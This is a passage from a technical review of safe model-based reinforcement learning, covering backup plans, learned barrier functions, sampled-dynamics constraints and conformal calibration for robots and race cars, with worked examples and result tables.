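$$n^\top p_k + \sqrt{n^\top Q_k\, n} \le c .$$

The square root is the safety margin, and it comes from the data rather than from an engineer's guess. The planner applies this test to every side of the allowed region at each step and to every side of the terminal set at the last step.

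### Keeping the last good plan

A planner is recursively feasible if finding a valid plan now guarantees that it can find one at the next step too. Koller and colleagues can't prove this for their planner, because the next plan has to reach one step further and its last ellipsoid may not fit into the terminal set. They avoid the problem by keeping the old plan:

```
plan <- the backup controller at every step
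for each time step:
    search for a new plan that meets every constraint
        and ends in the terminal safe set
    if the search succeeds:
        plan <- the new plan
    else:
        remove the first step of the old plan
        add the backup controller at its end
    execute the first step of the plan
    update the Gaussian process with the new observation
```

Suppose the planner finds a four-step plan and its next three searches all fail. The agent then carries out steps two, three and four of the old plan, which bring it into the terminal set, and the backup controller takes over. S-RS and RCE have no such fallback. When all their candidates fail, they choose the least bad one, even if the remaining steps of the previous plan would have led to safety.

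If the agent starts in the terminal set, the method keeps it within all constraints at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on the risk at each step, which still allows risk to add up over an episode. The proof also requires deterministic dynamics and a backup controller that keeps the system safe. In the 2018 version, this controller had to keep the system inside the terminal set forever. The extended version lets the system leave the set as long as it stays within the constraints.

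The extended version also plans two trajectories at once. It uses a short one to prove that the agent can return to safety, and a longer one to estimate performance with a less cautious prediction. Both must begin with the same action. The lengths differ for the same reason that a racing driver needs to think only a moment ahead to know that an emergency stop is possible, but much further ahead to choose the best line through a bend.

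### Pendulums that must not fall

Koller and colleagues explored the dynamics of a simulated pendulum near the upright position and measured how much information the samples gave about $g$ for safety horizons of one to five steps. With one step, the pendulum could go only slightly outside the terminal set, and new samples soon stopped adding information. Four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the terminal set, so the planner had to keep the pendulum closer to upright at first.

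In the other experiment, a cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail to a point 0.4 metres before the rail's end without dropping the pole. The team compared their planner, which had a two-step safety plan, with one that used approximate probability limits and had no safety plan. Each failure rate in the table comes from six repetitions of eight episodes. The distance score is the squared distance to the goal, summed over each episode and averaged over the episodes without a failure, so lower is better.

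| Steps in the performance plan | Failures without safety plan | Failures with safety plan | Distance score without | Distance score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

Without a safety plan, the planner failed with a 5-step horizon because it didn't look far enough ahead, as in the braking example. With a 15-step horizon, it failed because it often couldn't find any plan that met the constraints and had no old plan to fall back on. Adding the safety plan removed both kinds of failure and hardly affected performance at 15 steps.

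With 48 episodes per setting, zero failures is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The proof doesn't rule out such a rate, because the team set $\beta$ to 2 instead of the theoretical value, which they considered too conservative. They also designed the backup controller using the system's true equations. An agent that has to learn those equations wouldn't normally have such a good controller.

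### Network ensembles and a growing terminal set

Gaussian processes become slow with a lot of data, and Koller and colleagues limited theirs to 150 training points. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network predicts its own sequence of ellipsoids. A plan passes only if every ellipsoid from every network satisfies the constraints and every network's last ellipsoid lies in the terminal set. This test is similar to RCE's worst-case rule but stricter, because it checks whole regions instead of single predicted states.

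A separately trained policy proposes an action, and the planner, which doesn't optimize the reward itself, looks for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. Koller and colleagues had warned about this design with a small example. An agent stands at 0 on a number line and can move one step left, move one step right or stay. Position $-1$ has a reward of 2 but is unsafe, and position $+1$ is safe and has a reward of 1. The policy proposes moving left. The closest safe action is to stay, so the agent remains at 0 forever, although moving right would be safe and better.

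The terminal set also comes from data. It begins as the region of the starting states and later becomes the smallest convex region around all states in which the planner had found a valid plan, with those states added after a delay of several training rounds. The delay keeps the planner from immediately relying on states that appear safe only because the model is wrong. But a convex region contains every point between its members, so this approach wouldn't suit an area with an obstacle in the middle.

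The method needs 8,000 initial steps of safe driving data (less than three minutes at 50 steps per second) but no examples of violations. Its safety argument depends on the strong assumption that the real path always stays inside or between the predicted ellipsoids. At each step, the formula enlarges an ellipsoid by only one predicted standard deviation. For normally distributed noise in two dimensions, a region of that size contains the next state just 39% of the time, so much of the safety margin has to come from the disagreement between networks.

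Gronauer and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone, using five random seeds. It had far fewer violations during training than most of the five model-free methods they compared it with, although one did about as well on the drone. Adding a rough physics model whose parameters were off by 20% reduced violations by roughly another factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone. The cart remained difficult because an upright pole is unstable, and any growth of the terminal set soon leads to states in which the controller can't yet keep the pole up.

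Falling back on the old plan doesn't always work in practice. The solver found no valid plan in 0% to 2% of steps on most tasks, but in up to about 39% on the arm, and one failure often led to several more. If the solver fails as many times in a row as the plan has steps, the old plan runs out, and the method replaces the hard constraints with large penalties. Computation also limits the method. The team used networks with at most 20 units per hidden layer and constrained no more than two state variables.

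### Barrier functions

A terminal set tests only the end of a plan. A barrier function $h$ lets the planner test every step. It gives each state a number that is non-negative on the safe set, and it limits how quickly that number may fall:

$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge \kappa\, h(s_k), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1 .$$

If this condition holds at every step, then $h(s_k) \ge \kappa^k h(s_0) \ge 0$, and the system never leaves the safe set.

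For the vehicle at distance $d$ from the wall, a good choice is the room left over after an emergency stop:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 0.35 metres and 1.5 metres per second, $h = 0.35 - 0.375 = -0.025$, so the state counts as unsafe even though the vehicle hasn't touched anything.

The factor $\kappa$ determines how early the vehicle slows down. With steps of 0.02 seconds, driving at full speed lowers $h$ by 0.03 per step. If $\kappa = 0.95$, $h$ may fall by at most 5% per step, so the vehicle can drive at full speed only while $h$ is at least 0.6, which corresponds to a distance of at least 0.975 metres from the wall. At 0.9 metres, it has to brake at just under 0.4 metres per second squared, about an eighth of its maximum. With $\kappa = 0$, it could drive at full speed until it was 0.405 metres from the wall, and would then have to brake as hard as possible.

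A function that separates safe from unsafe states is a valid barrier function only if, from every state with $h \ge 0$, at least one available action satisfies the condition. With $h = d$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, for example, the vehicle may drive at full speed until it is 0.3 metres from the wall without violating the condition. By then it can no longer stop in time, and no available braking force can satisfy the condition.

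### PECTS: a barrier check with a margin

In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) learn the barrier function $h$ and the dynamics together. Their planner, PECTS, uses a PETS ensemble for the dynamics and rewards, and a separate network for $h$. They train $h$ on readings from a safety sensor that marks nearby states as safe or unsafe. Two terms in the training objective push $h$ above a small positive value on the safe states and below a small negative value on the unsafe ones. A third encourages $h$ to satisfy the barrier condition on recorded states and actions.

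Because the dynamics are random, PECTS requires the condition only on average: the expected value of $h(s_{k+1})$ must be at least $\kappa h(s_k)$. Computing that average exactly would require many samples for every action, so the planner uses a lower bound. The network for $h$ has a built-in limit $L$ on its slope. If the next state lands a distance $x$ from the predicted mean $\mu$, its barrier value is therefore at least $h(\mu) - Lx$. The average distance from the mean is at most $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$, where $\Sigma$ is the predicted covariance and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the variances. This gives the margin

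$$\Gamma = h(\mu) - \kappa\, h(s) - L\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma},$$

and an action passes if $\Gamma \ge 0$.

The team used $\kappa = 0.95$ and $L = 1$. For their acceleration-controlled robot, the simulated noise makes the last term about 0.003. Suppose the current state has $h(s) = 0.40$, so $\kappa h(s) = 0.38$. An action with $h(\mu) = 0.390$ has a margin of $0.390 - 0.380 - 0.003 = 0.007$ and passes. An action with $h(\mu) = 0.381$ has a margin of $-0.002$ and fails, although it would pass without the noise term.

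Close to the boundary, the noise term forces the robot to move away from it. At $h(s) = 0.06$, an action that leaves $h$ unchanged has zero margin. At $h(s) = 0.02$, the predicted value has to rise to at least 0.022.

### Repairing unsafe sequences

PECTS tests each candidate sequence with several particles, each using a randomly chosen network at each step. If the margin is negative for any particle, the sequence is unsafe from that step on. Discarding all such sequences would waste most of the samples. If each step had an independent 80% chance of passing, only about 2 of 500 candidates would survive 25 steps.

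The planner therefore repairs unsafe sequences as it goes along. If a candidate fails at step 7, the planner replaces its first seven actions with those of a randomly chosen candidate that is still safe, copies that candidate's predicted states and reward, and continues with the original eighth action. The batch stays full unless every candidate fails at the same step. But the copies share their early actions, so in the example with 500 candidates, only about 70 different first actions would remain after 25 steps.

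The search has two stages:

1. Draw a batch of smoothed sequences around the previous plan, shifted by one step, and repair the unsafe ones.
2. Compute the weighted average of the batch, as in MPPI.
3. Draw and repair a second batch around that average.
4. Execute the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward in the second batch.

Ordinary MPPI would execute the average, which can steer the robot into an obstacle that every sequence in the batch avoids. An average of safe plans is guaranteed to be safe only if the set of safe plans is convex, and an obstacle that the robot can pass on either side makes that set non-convex. PECTS uses the average only to decide where to search next, and executes a sequence that has itself passed the check.

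If all candidates fail at the same step, the planner resets the average to zero and starts again. After five failed attempts, it enters a recovery mode that ignores the reward and the hard constraint, and looks for the sequence with the largest

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=0}^{H-1}\frac{\Gamma_\tau}{\tau+1}\Big].$$

The first step has a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Unlike a safety cost of 0 or 1, the margin also shows how far a plan is from being acceptable, so the planner can move towards safety even when no plan is acceptable. The planner needed to do this early in training but never in the final evaluation.

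### How much model error the margin absorbs

Kaypak and colleagues prove how model errors weaken the check. Suppose the predicted mean is off by at most $\varepsilon_\mu$, and the network underestimates the spread $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$ by at most $\varepsilon_q$. An action that passed with margin $\Gamma$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[h(s_{k+1})] \ge \kappa\, h(s_k) + \Gamma - L(\varepsilon_\mu + \varepsilon_q).$$

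With $L = 1$, the action with a margin of 0.007 can therefore tolerate a combined error of up to 0.007, while an action with a margin of zero can tolerate none. Training encourages a positive margin on recorded data, but the planner also accepts a margin of zero, and a search for high reward will often favour actions that only just pass.

If the error exceeds the margin by only 0.002 at every step, the expected barrier value can drift down to $-0.002/0.05 = -0.04$, but no further. Training places the learned boundary slightly outside the obstacles, so the robot may still avoid a collision.

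The inequality depends only on the error over one step, because the planner executes one action and then observes the real state. This is an advantage over checks that rely on 20-step predictions, whose errors can grow exponentially. But safety then relies on $h$ being correct. If the network gives a positive value to a state from which a crash is certain, adding a margin for errors in the dynamics will not correct that mistake.

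### Six tasks without a violation

The team tested PECTS in simulation with three robots. Two of them, a unicycle and a car, accept speed commands directly, while the third accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared. Each robot had two tasks: circling between two walls and driving to a goal among obstacles. For each method and task, the team trained five policies and ran each on the same 200 episodes.

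The most informative comparison is with a PETS planner that subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every predicted unsafe state. The planner used a classifier trained on the same kind of sensor readings. "Safe" is the percentage of episodes without a violation. The result is the average return for circling and, for the other tasks, the percentage of episodes that reached the goal.

| Task | PECTS: safe (%) | PECTS: result | PETS with penalty: safe (%) | PETS with penalty: result |
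|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 100 | 1,195 | 100 | 1,275 |
| Unicycle, goal | 100 | 99.9% | 100 | 90.8% |
| Car, circle | 100 | 1,154 | 89.5 | 1,239 |
| Car, goal | 100 | 98.0% | 100 | 77.4% |
| Accelerating robot, circle | 100 | 1,107 | 100 | 1,149 |
| Accelerating robot, goal | 100 | 100% | 100 | 99.5% |

PECTS had no violations in 6,000 episodes. The planner with the penalty also had none on five tasks, and it earned more reward than PECTS on two of the three circle tasks. All of its violations came from the car on the circle, where it broke the constraint in 105 of 1,000 episodes. One badly trained policy out of five could account for all 105. PECTS has a clearer advantage in reaching goals, especially with the car.

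None of the three model-free methods stayed safe on every task, despite training for 5,000 episodes instead of 500. The best of them, Lagrangian PPO, was perfectly safe only when the accelerating robot drove in a circle. It also had the highest return of any method on that task, 1,270.

These tasks barely test whether a barrier function keeps a robot safe after the planning horizon ends. The unicycle and the car can stop within a single step, so they are never moving too fast to avoid a wall. The accelerating robot has the same top speed and braking power as the vehicle in the opening example and needs 0.5 seconds to stop, but its planning horizon is also 0.5 seconds. Its safety sensor also enlarges the robot's body in proportion to the square of its approach speed before checking for a collision, so the labels already include a braking distance. The penalised planner learned from these labels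 too. Kaypak and colleagues list the reliance on such a complex sensor as a limitation. A 0.2-second horizon and ordinary collision labels would have tested the barrier function much better.

The results also cover only the trained policies. The barrier function and the dynamics model are both unreliable at the start of training, and the evaluation leaves out the violations that result.

### A guarantee that is nearly empty

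Satisfying the barrier condition on average doesn't rule out a violation, because unlucky noise can still push the robot over the boundary. An existing theorem limits the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps:

$$P \le \exp\!\Big(x-(x+y)\,\ln\big(1+\tfrac{x}{y}\big)\Big), \qquad x = \frac{h(s_0)\,\kappa^{K}}{\delta}, \quad y = \frac{K\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ limits the standard deviation of $h$ after one step, and $\delta$ is the furthest $h$ can fall below its expected value in one step. The network's output lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the only guaranteed limit is $\delta = 2$, but the noise changes $h$ by only around 0.001 per step. The theorem therefore allows for drops about a thousand times larger than the noise causes, and in the car example its bound stayed close to 1 for the whole episode.

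Kaypak and colleagues derive a better bound by using a much smaller $\delta$ and adding the probability that the noise exceeds $\delta$ at some step. With the car's noise and a barrier value of 0.1, the original bound for 25 steps is about 92% and the new one is about 0.1%. For 50 steps, the new bound rises to about 37%. The factor $\kappa^K$ causes most of this increase, since $0.95^{25}$ is 0.28 and $0.95^{50}$ is 0.08. For a whole episode of 1,000 steps, the bound is uninformative. It also assumes that the learned safe set lies inside the real one, and the team calculated it with the true noise, which an agent wouldn't know.

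### A barrier function from a backup policy

The terminal set and the barrier function are closely related. Yin, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, build a barrier function from a backup policy $\pi$. Let $m(s)$ be the clearance in state $s$, which is negative in a collision. (The paper uses the opposite sign.) The barrier value is the smallest clearance that the system would ever have if it followed $\pi$ from now on:

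$$h_\pi(s_0) = \min_{k \ge 0} m(s_k).$$

If this minimum is non-negative, the policy stays safe forever. Following the policy for one step removes one term from the minimum, so the value can't fall, which means at least one action always satisfies the barrier condition. In the opening example, let $\pi$ be "brake as hard as possible". The smallest clearance is then the distance left after stopping, $d - v^2/(2b)$, which is the same function as before.

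Nobody can simulate an infinite future for every state, so the team trains a network to approximate $h_\pi$. It learns from the relation

$$h_\pi(s) = \min\big\{m(s),\ (1-\gamma)\,m(s) + \gamma\,h_\pi(s')\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state under $\pi$ and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Without the discount, the network could satisfy the relation by giving every state the same very low value. When the planner uses the network, it takes the smaller of the network's output and the current clearance, so a state in collision can never count as safe. The network may still rate other states wrongly, and proving that a neural network is a valid barrier function is often computationally infeasible.

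The planner uses MPPI and, like PECTS, repairs unsafe candidates by replacing their first actions. For a simplified case where half of the actions at each step are unsafe, Yin and colleagues prove that without repair, the variance of the MPPI average doubles with every extra step. In simulated racing, adding the repair step to an earlier planner, Shield MPPI, reduced the number of candidates it needed to reach the same collision rate from 190 to 40. Unlike PECTS, the planner executes the average, which they acknowledge may break the constraint.

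Shield MPPI is a useful comparison because its barrier function measures only distance, like the invalid one in the wall example. Shield MPPI also served as the backup policy $\pi$ for training the new barrier function. The new function therefore marks a state as unsafe if Shield MPPI would crash from it, even if a better policy could avoid the crash. This makes the new function cautious, but it doesn't require a perfect backup policy.

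The PECTS experiments did not directly test a short horizon, but an experiment with a simulated drone did. The drone had to fly through a narrow corridor close to the ground. With a horizon of ten steps, Shield MPPI flew on until the obstacles came within range, and it often crashed. The new planner began to descend before any obstacle appeared in its predictions, and it did not crash at any horizon tested. As the horizon grew longer, its success rate first rose, then fell because the drone stayed safe but no longer found its way into the corridor.

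In a racing simulation with a target speed of 12 metres per second, 30 candidates and 15 steps, the new planner left the track completely in 4% of runs, compared with 46% for Shield MPPI, 98% for plain MPPI and 100% for CEM. It still made about 74 decisions per second on a laptop processor. In another racing test with random disturbances, the car touched the track boundary in nearly every run with every planner, but it almost never left the track with the new one.

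The team also drove a real one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track. In the first test, they deliberately gave it an objective that rewarded unsafe states. Plain MPPI steered straight into the nearest boundary, and Shield MPPI crashed at the first turn. The new planner completed ten laps without a collision, though the car swerved from side to side because the objective kept drawing it towards the edge. In the second test, the team set the target speed far too high. Plain MPPI crashed at the second turn and Shield MPPI at the seventh, while the new planner had no accidents.

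These are the strongest results here for safety beyond the horizon, but the planner has an easier task than PECTS because, as Kaypak and colleagues point out, it doesn't have to discover the dynamics and constraints while it learns. The results on the car therefore show that an approximate barrier function can work on real hardware, but not that an agent can learn one safely by driving.

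## Safety under many sampled models: a race car that learns on hardware

Yin and colleagues trained their barrier function before they put the real car on the track. Vignola and colleagues took on a harder task, in which a remote-controlled race car keeps learning as it drives and its expected safety cost must stay within the limit in every episode. Their method, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), starts by drawing $M$ plausible dynamics functions from a statistical model. Before each episode, it trains a policy to maximize predicted return while staying within the limit, with a margin, under all $M$ functions. The agent follows that policy for the whole episode, and the new data improve the model.

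RCE also takes a worst case over several models, but nothing ensures that any of its four or five networks is accurate. A proof for SBSRL gives the number of functions the agent must draw so that at least one is likely to be close to the true dynamics.

### One close draw is enough

The statistical model is a Gaussian process, as in the work of Koller and colleagues. It has a prior mean $\mu$, which is a rough guess at the dynamics from a simulator or old data, and a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. With high probability, the true dynamics stay within a band around the model's mean prediction $\mu_n$ at every state and action and in every episode $n$. This guarantee again requires a known bound $B$ on the size and roughness of the prior's error, which implies that the true dynamics are never more than $B$ prior standard deviations from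 the prior mean.

Ideally, the agent would check each policy against the worst function in the band, but there are infinitely many of them. SBSRL checks the $M$ sampled functions instead:

$$J_c(\pi, f^m_n) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \quad \text{for every } m = 1, \dots, M.$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected total safety cost, $d$ is the limit and $\Delta_\zeta$ is the margin. If one of the functions is within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true function everywhere, and the margin covers the effect of that distance, the policy also respects the limit in reality, even if the agent cannot identify which function is close.

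Scenario optimisation, an older technique, also tests decisions on random samples, but its guarantee covers only further samples from the same distribution. Vignola and colleagues treat the true dynamics as one fixed function, which doesn't have to be a typical sample from that distribution.

A computer can't store a whole random function, but it can draw the function's value at the first state and action, treat that value as an exact observation, and draw the next value conditioned on it. The values of each sampled function are then consistent with one another wherever the agent goes.

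### How many draws the proof needs

Suppose a single draw is close to the truth with probability $p$. By the same reasoning as for the number of candidates in random shooting, the chance that all $M$ draws miss is at most $\delta$ if

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 299 draws, which would be affordable. The trouble is $p$ itself. The proof by Vignola and colleagues, which adapts an earlier theorem, puts it at no less than

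$$p = \exp\!\Big(-d_x\big(\tfrac12 B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\big)\Big),$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state components. The formula has three parts:

- A draw of one component stays within $\zeta$ of the prior mean with probability $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$, which gets smaller as $\zeta$ shrinks.
- The target is the truth and not the prior mean, and this shift multiplies the probability by at least $e^{-B^2/2}$.
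- All $d_x$ components have to be close in the same draw, so their probabilities multiply.

The table gives the number of draws for $\delta = 0.05$. It sets $\phi$ to zero, which is more favourable than any real case.

| State components | $B$ | Chance that one draw is close | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 14% | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.034% | about 8,900 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0000015% | about 197 million |

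If each component also had only a 10% chance of staying within $\zeta$ of the prior mean, the last figure would rise by a factor of 10,000, to about 2 trillion. Vignola and colleagues call the bound a conservative worst case and report that far fewer draws are enough in practice.

### The margin and the shrinking band

The margin is

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

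where $T$ is the length of an episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of one step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. The square on $T$ appears because a model error at any step can change the costs of all the steps after it. Oddly, the margin grows as the noise shrinks. The proof compares the possible next states under the two models, and noise makes them overlap.

With four components, 100 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and $\sigma_w = 0.01$, a distance of $\zeta = 10^{-7}$ requires a margin of 0.2. At $\zeta = 10^{-6}$ the margin is 2, so no policy can pass if the limit is $d = 1$. A smaller $\zeta$ reduces the margin but requires more draws.

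The agent draws its functions before it has any data, so many of them soon contradict what it observes. SBSRL therefore truncates their predictions to the current band. If a function predicts that the car will slow by 3.0 metres per second, and the band runs from 1.8 to 2.6, the prediction becomes 2.6. When the true value lies inside the band, truncation can only bring a prediction closer to it, so the close function stays close. The other functions become less extreme with every episode, and more policies pass the check.

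Together, these steps guarantee with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ that every policy the agent runs has an expected total cost within the limit. The $2\delta$ includes one $\delta$ for the draws and one for the band. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can exceed it.

### Exploring only when the best policy teaches too little

A safe agent can get stuck. If it always runs the policy that currently looks best, it may never collect the data that would show a better one to be safe. Many methods add a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states, but then someone has to decide how much reward a given amount of information is worth. Vignola and colleagues make exploration a constraint instead:

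$$J_{s_n}(\pi, \mu_n) \ge d^{\,n}_\sigma .$$

The left side is the model's total uncertainty along the path that it predicts for the policy, and the right side is a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 5. In an early episode, the safe policy with the highest return has a total uncertainty of 7, so the agent runs it. Later that policy's uncertainty falls to 2, so the agent has to switch to a safe policy with a slightly lower return and an uncertainty of at least 5. Eventually no safe policy has an uncertainty that high. The model is then accurate for every safe policy, so the agent can stop exploring and choose the one with the highest predicted return.

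Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach through a chain of small, safe changes. If a car can pass a pond on either side, but every policy in between drives into the water, the agent may never discover the route on the other side.

### Pendulum, cart-pole and race car

The first experiments used Gaussian processes to swing up a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart. The safety cost was the pendulum's angular speed in one task and the cart's distance from the centre in the other. The planner searched for action sequences with a variant of CEM and used 30 draws. With four state components, 30 draws satisfy the bound only if $B$ is below about 1.1, even with $\phi = 0$.

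SBSRL stayed within the limit in every training episode on both tasks, across five random seeds, and its final return was close to the best possible. A version that applied the constraint only to the model's average prediction broke the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier method that only explores during its first few episodes.

The main tests departed from the theory in two further ways. The search subtracted a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit, so it could in principle trade safety for reward. The team also drew every transition independently instead of following whole functions. Independent errors partly cancel along a path, but an error about something like weak brakes persists at every step. In a separate comparison, whole functions drawn at the start did as well as independent draws, with no violations. Functions redrawn before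 every episode led to a small violation on the cart-pole task, and the reported mean and spread match one bad seed out of five.

The race car makes 60 decisions per second, and its controls and position measurements are delayed, so the team gave the model the last five measurements and actions, 45 numbers in all. Gaussian processes scale badly to inputs of that size and to large data sets, so the team replaced them with an ensemble of five neural networks. They also trained a policy network that chooses actions directly from the measurements. A second network, the critic, estimates the policy's total cost under each of the five models, and training pushes all five estimates below the limit. The car doesn't predict the outcome of its actions while it drives, so it can't check whether an action would lead to a collision before taking it.

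Before learning online, the team recorded 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but mediocre policy and used them to train the first version of every learned component. The car then had to reach a goal behind a row of tyres. The safety cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact. Over 75 episodes with each of three seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit while the reward rose above that of the starting policy. A version that averaged the five cost estimates had higher costs during training.

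This planner learned on real hardware, which has been tried with few others in this area. But the result averages only three seeds, and an average can hide one hard collision. The proof doesn't cover the result either. Vignola and colleagues call the neural version a heuristic, because nothing guarantees that one of its five networks is close to the true dynamics. The better evidence for it comes from simulation, where it stayed within the limit in all 25 runs on each of five tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. On a cart-pole task, five networks were enough, and larger ensembles stayed further from the limit but earned slightly less reward.

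### The same constraint inside MPC

The theorem about close draws comes from *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), which presents a planner. The planner searches for a single action sequence that is safe under all the sampled functions. At every time step, a numerical solver predicts one path per function. Every path has to satisfy the constraints with a margin and end in a terminal safe set.

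The guarantee is stricter than SBSRL's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system satisfies its constraints at every step, however long it runs. This requires the noise to have a known maximum and someone to supply the terminal set.

Sampling whole functions also makes the planner less cautious than the one by Koller and colleagues. Their ellipsoids allow the model's error to take its worst value independently at every step, but a real system has the same dynamics throughout. If a car steers 5% less than predicted, it doesn't steer 5% more a moment later. Each sampled function has one consistent error, so the planner only adds a ball around each path to cover noise and the remaining distance $\zeta$. The ball grows along the path like the earlier bound on prediction errors but starts from a much smaller error.

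Prajapat and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated car that swerves into another lane and back. The plan covered 51 steps, or about three seconds. They used a suitable distance measure and added feedback to reduce the growth factor per step to 1.0016, so the radius after 51 steps is only about 53 times the radius after one. They tried 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws, and the predicted region became tighter each time, until the whole manoeuvre fitted inside the track. The ellipsoids of the other approach were already extremely large after 14 steps, and the computation failed beyond that.

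A second example, balancing a pendulum, needed far fewer draws. Seventy were enough for 99.9% confidence, which implies that about one draw in ten was close to the true dynamics. The planner drew its functions after the model had been fitted to 36 measurements, when the draws no longer varied much, and only one component of the dynamics was unknown. Even so, one solver iteration took about 105 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, while the pendulum needed a new action every 15 milliseconds. All the tests were in simulation.

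The planner also has to find a valid plan at every later step, and Koller and colleagues couldn't prove that theirs would. The planner here does this by discarding functions that turn out to be wrong. After each action, it predicts the rest of the old plan again from the newly observed state, and it discards any function whose new path differs from its old one by more than a fixed amount. A function within $\zeta$ of the truth can never differ by that much, so it is never discarded. For all the remaining functions, the old plan with one safe action added at the end is still valid.

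Exploration can also be a constraint in this setting. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) plan paths that are safe under every plausible dynamics function and lead to an informative state under at least one of them. The agent learns from that state if the system reaches it, and otherwise learns where the model was wrong. It learns in one continuous run, without resets, and always keeps a safe way back. In simulated car racing and drone flight, with ten seeds each, its accumulated tracking error was about a tenth that of either a planner that didn't learn or one that explored first. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds.

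### Conformal calibration: an error bound from held-out data

All these proofs need the bound $B$, and an engineer who doesn't know the dynamics can hardly be sure of it. Conformal calibration avoids the problem by measuring the model's errors on data that it didn't train on. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, apply it to a world model that plans from camera images. To bound the model's error over a plan of $T$ steps, the procedure is:

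1. Set aside $n$ recorded transitions and compute the model's prediction error $e_i$ on each.
2. Convert each error into a score $r_i = e_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} e_i$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes the directions in which errors tend to be large.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\delta/T)$, rounded up, as the limit $q$.
4. Plan as if any error with a score of up to $q$ could occur at every step.

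If a new error comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in their sorted list. With 999 held-out errors, ten steps and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is the 990th score. A new error exceeds it with probability at most 1%, so at least one of ten does so with probability at most 10%. The guarantee holds for any model, but an inaccurate one gets a large $q$.

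The planner then computes a tube, a region around the planned path that contains every state the errors could lead to, similar to Koller and colleagues' chain of ellipsoids. It chooses feedback corrections together with the plan to keep the tube narrow, and the whole tube must satisfy the constraints.

Nath and colleagues also calibrate the learned classifier that decides which embeddings are safe. They use held-out images of violations to choose a stricter threshold, so that at most a chosen share of such images would be classified as safe. RCE has no such protection against errors in its classifier.

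The theorem guarantees that the real path stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee was weak in some experiments. The rope task, for example, used an allowed error rate of 0.4. If that is the total for a plan, the guaranteed probability is only 60%, and if it applies to each of the ten steps, there is no guarantee. The tube also relies on a linear approximation of the model and omits the term that Koller and colleagues include to account for curvature.

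### When the planner chooses unfamiliar inputs

The rank argument requires the new scores to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that reordering them all wouldn't change their joint distribution. A planner can break this condition because its search tends to favour transitions that the model predicts badly. The limit $q$ may therefore be right for 99% of recorded transitions but wrong for most of those that the planner picks. The Gaussian process bound avoids this problem if its assumptions hold, because it covers every state and action at once.

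In response, Nath and colleagues take the calibration data from runs that resemble the planner's own, with varied starts and goals. They also fit an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the calibration states and require the whole tube to stay inside it.

Both measures help only in part. The ellipsoid restricts states but not combinations of state and action, which mattered in the tests by Seo and colleagues, so an unusual action in a familiar state still passes if it is within the general limits on actions. An ellipsoid also includes any gaps in the middle of the data. The calibration data come from the same expert runs that trained the model, and if some transitions served both purposes, the measured errors are too small. The theorem assumes exchangeability, so these problems do not contradict the proof, but the guarantee may not apply to the planner's actual choices.

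The experiments suggest that the tube helps anyway. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation, with about 35 runs per entry. The tasks were to move a two-jointed arm while avoiding certain joint angles, carry a cube without lifting it above 9 centimetres, and move a rope over an obstacle with two arms.

| Task | Tube and ellipsoid | Ellipsoid only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
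| Cube | 94.3 | 30.6 | 25.0 |
| Rope | 100 | 69.4 | 77.8 |

All three versions used the learned constraint. The tube made a large difference on the cube and the rope, while the ellipsoid alone made no clear difference. Having no violations in 35 runs is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 8%. Counting how often the real errors exceeded $q$ while the planner was in control would test the calibration more directly.

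The method was also slow, taking 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, while each step in the cube and rope data lasts 0.05 seconds. Nath and colleagues moved a real rope with two robot arms, but they used the planner without the tube or the safety constraint for that test.

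## Cooling data centres and heating buildings: planners with a fallback controller

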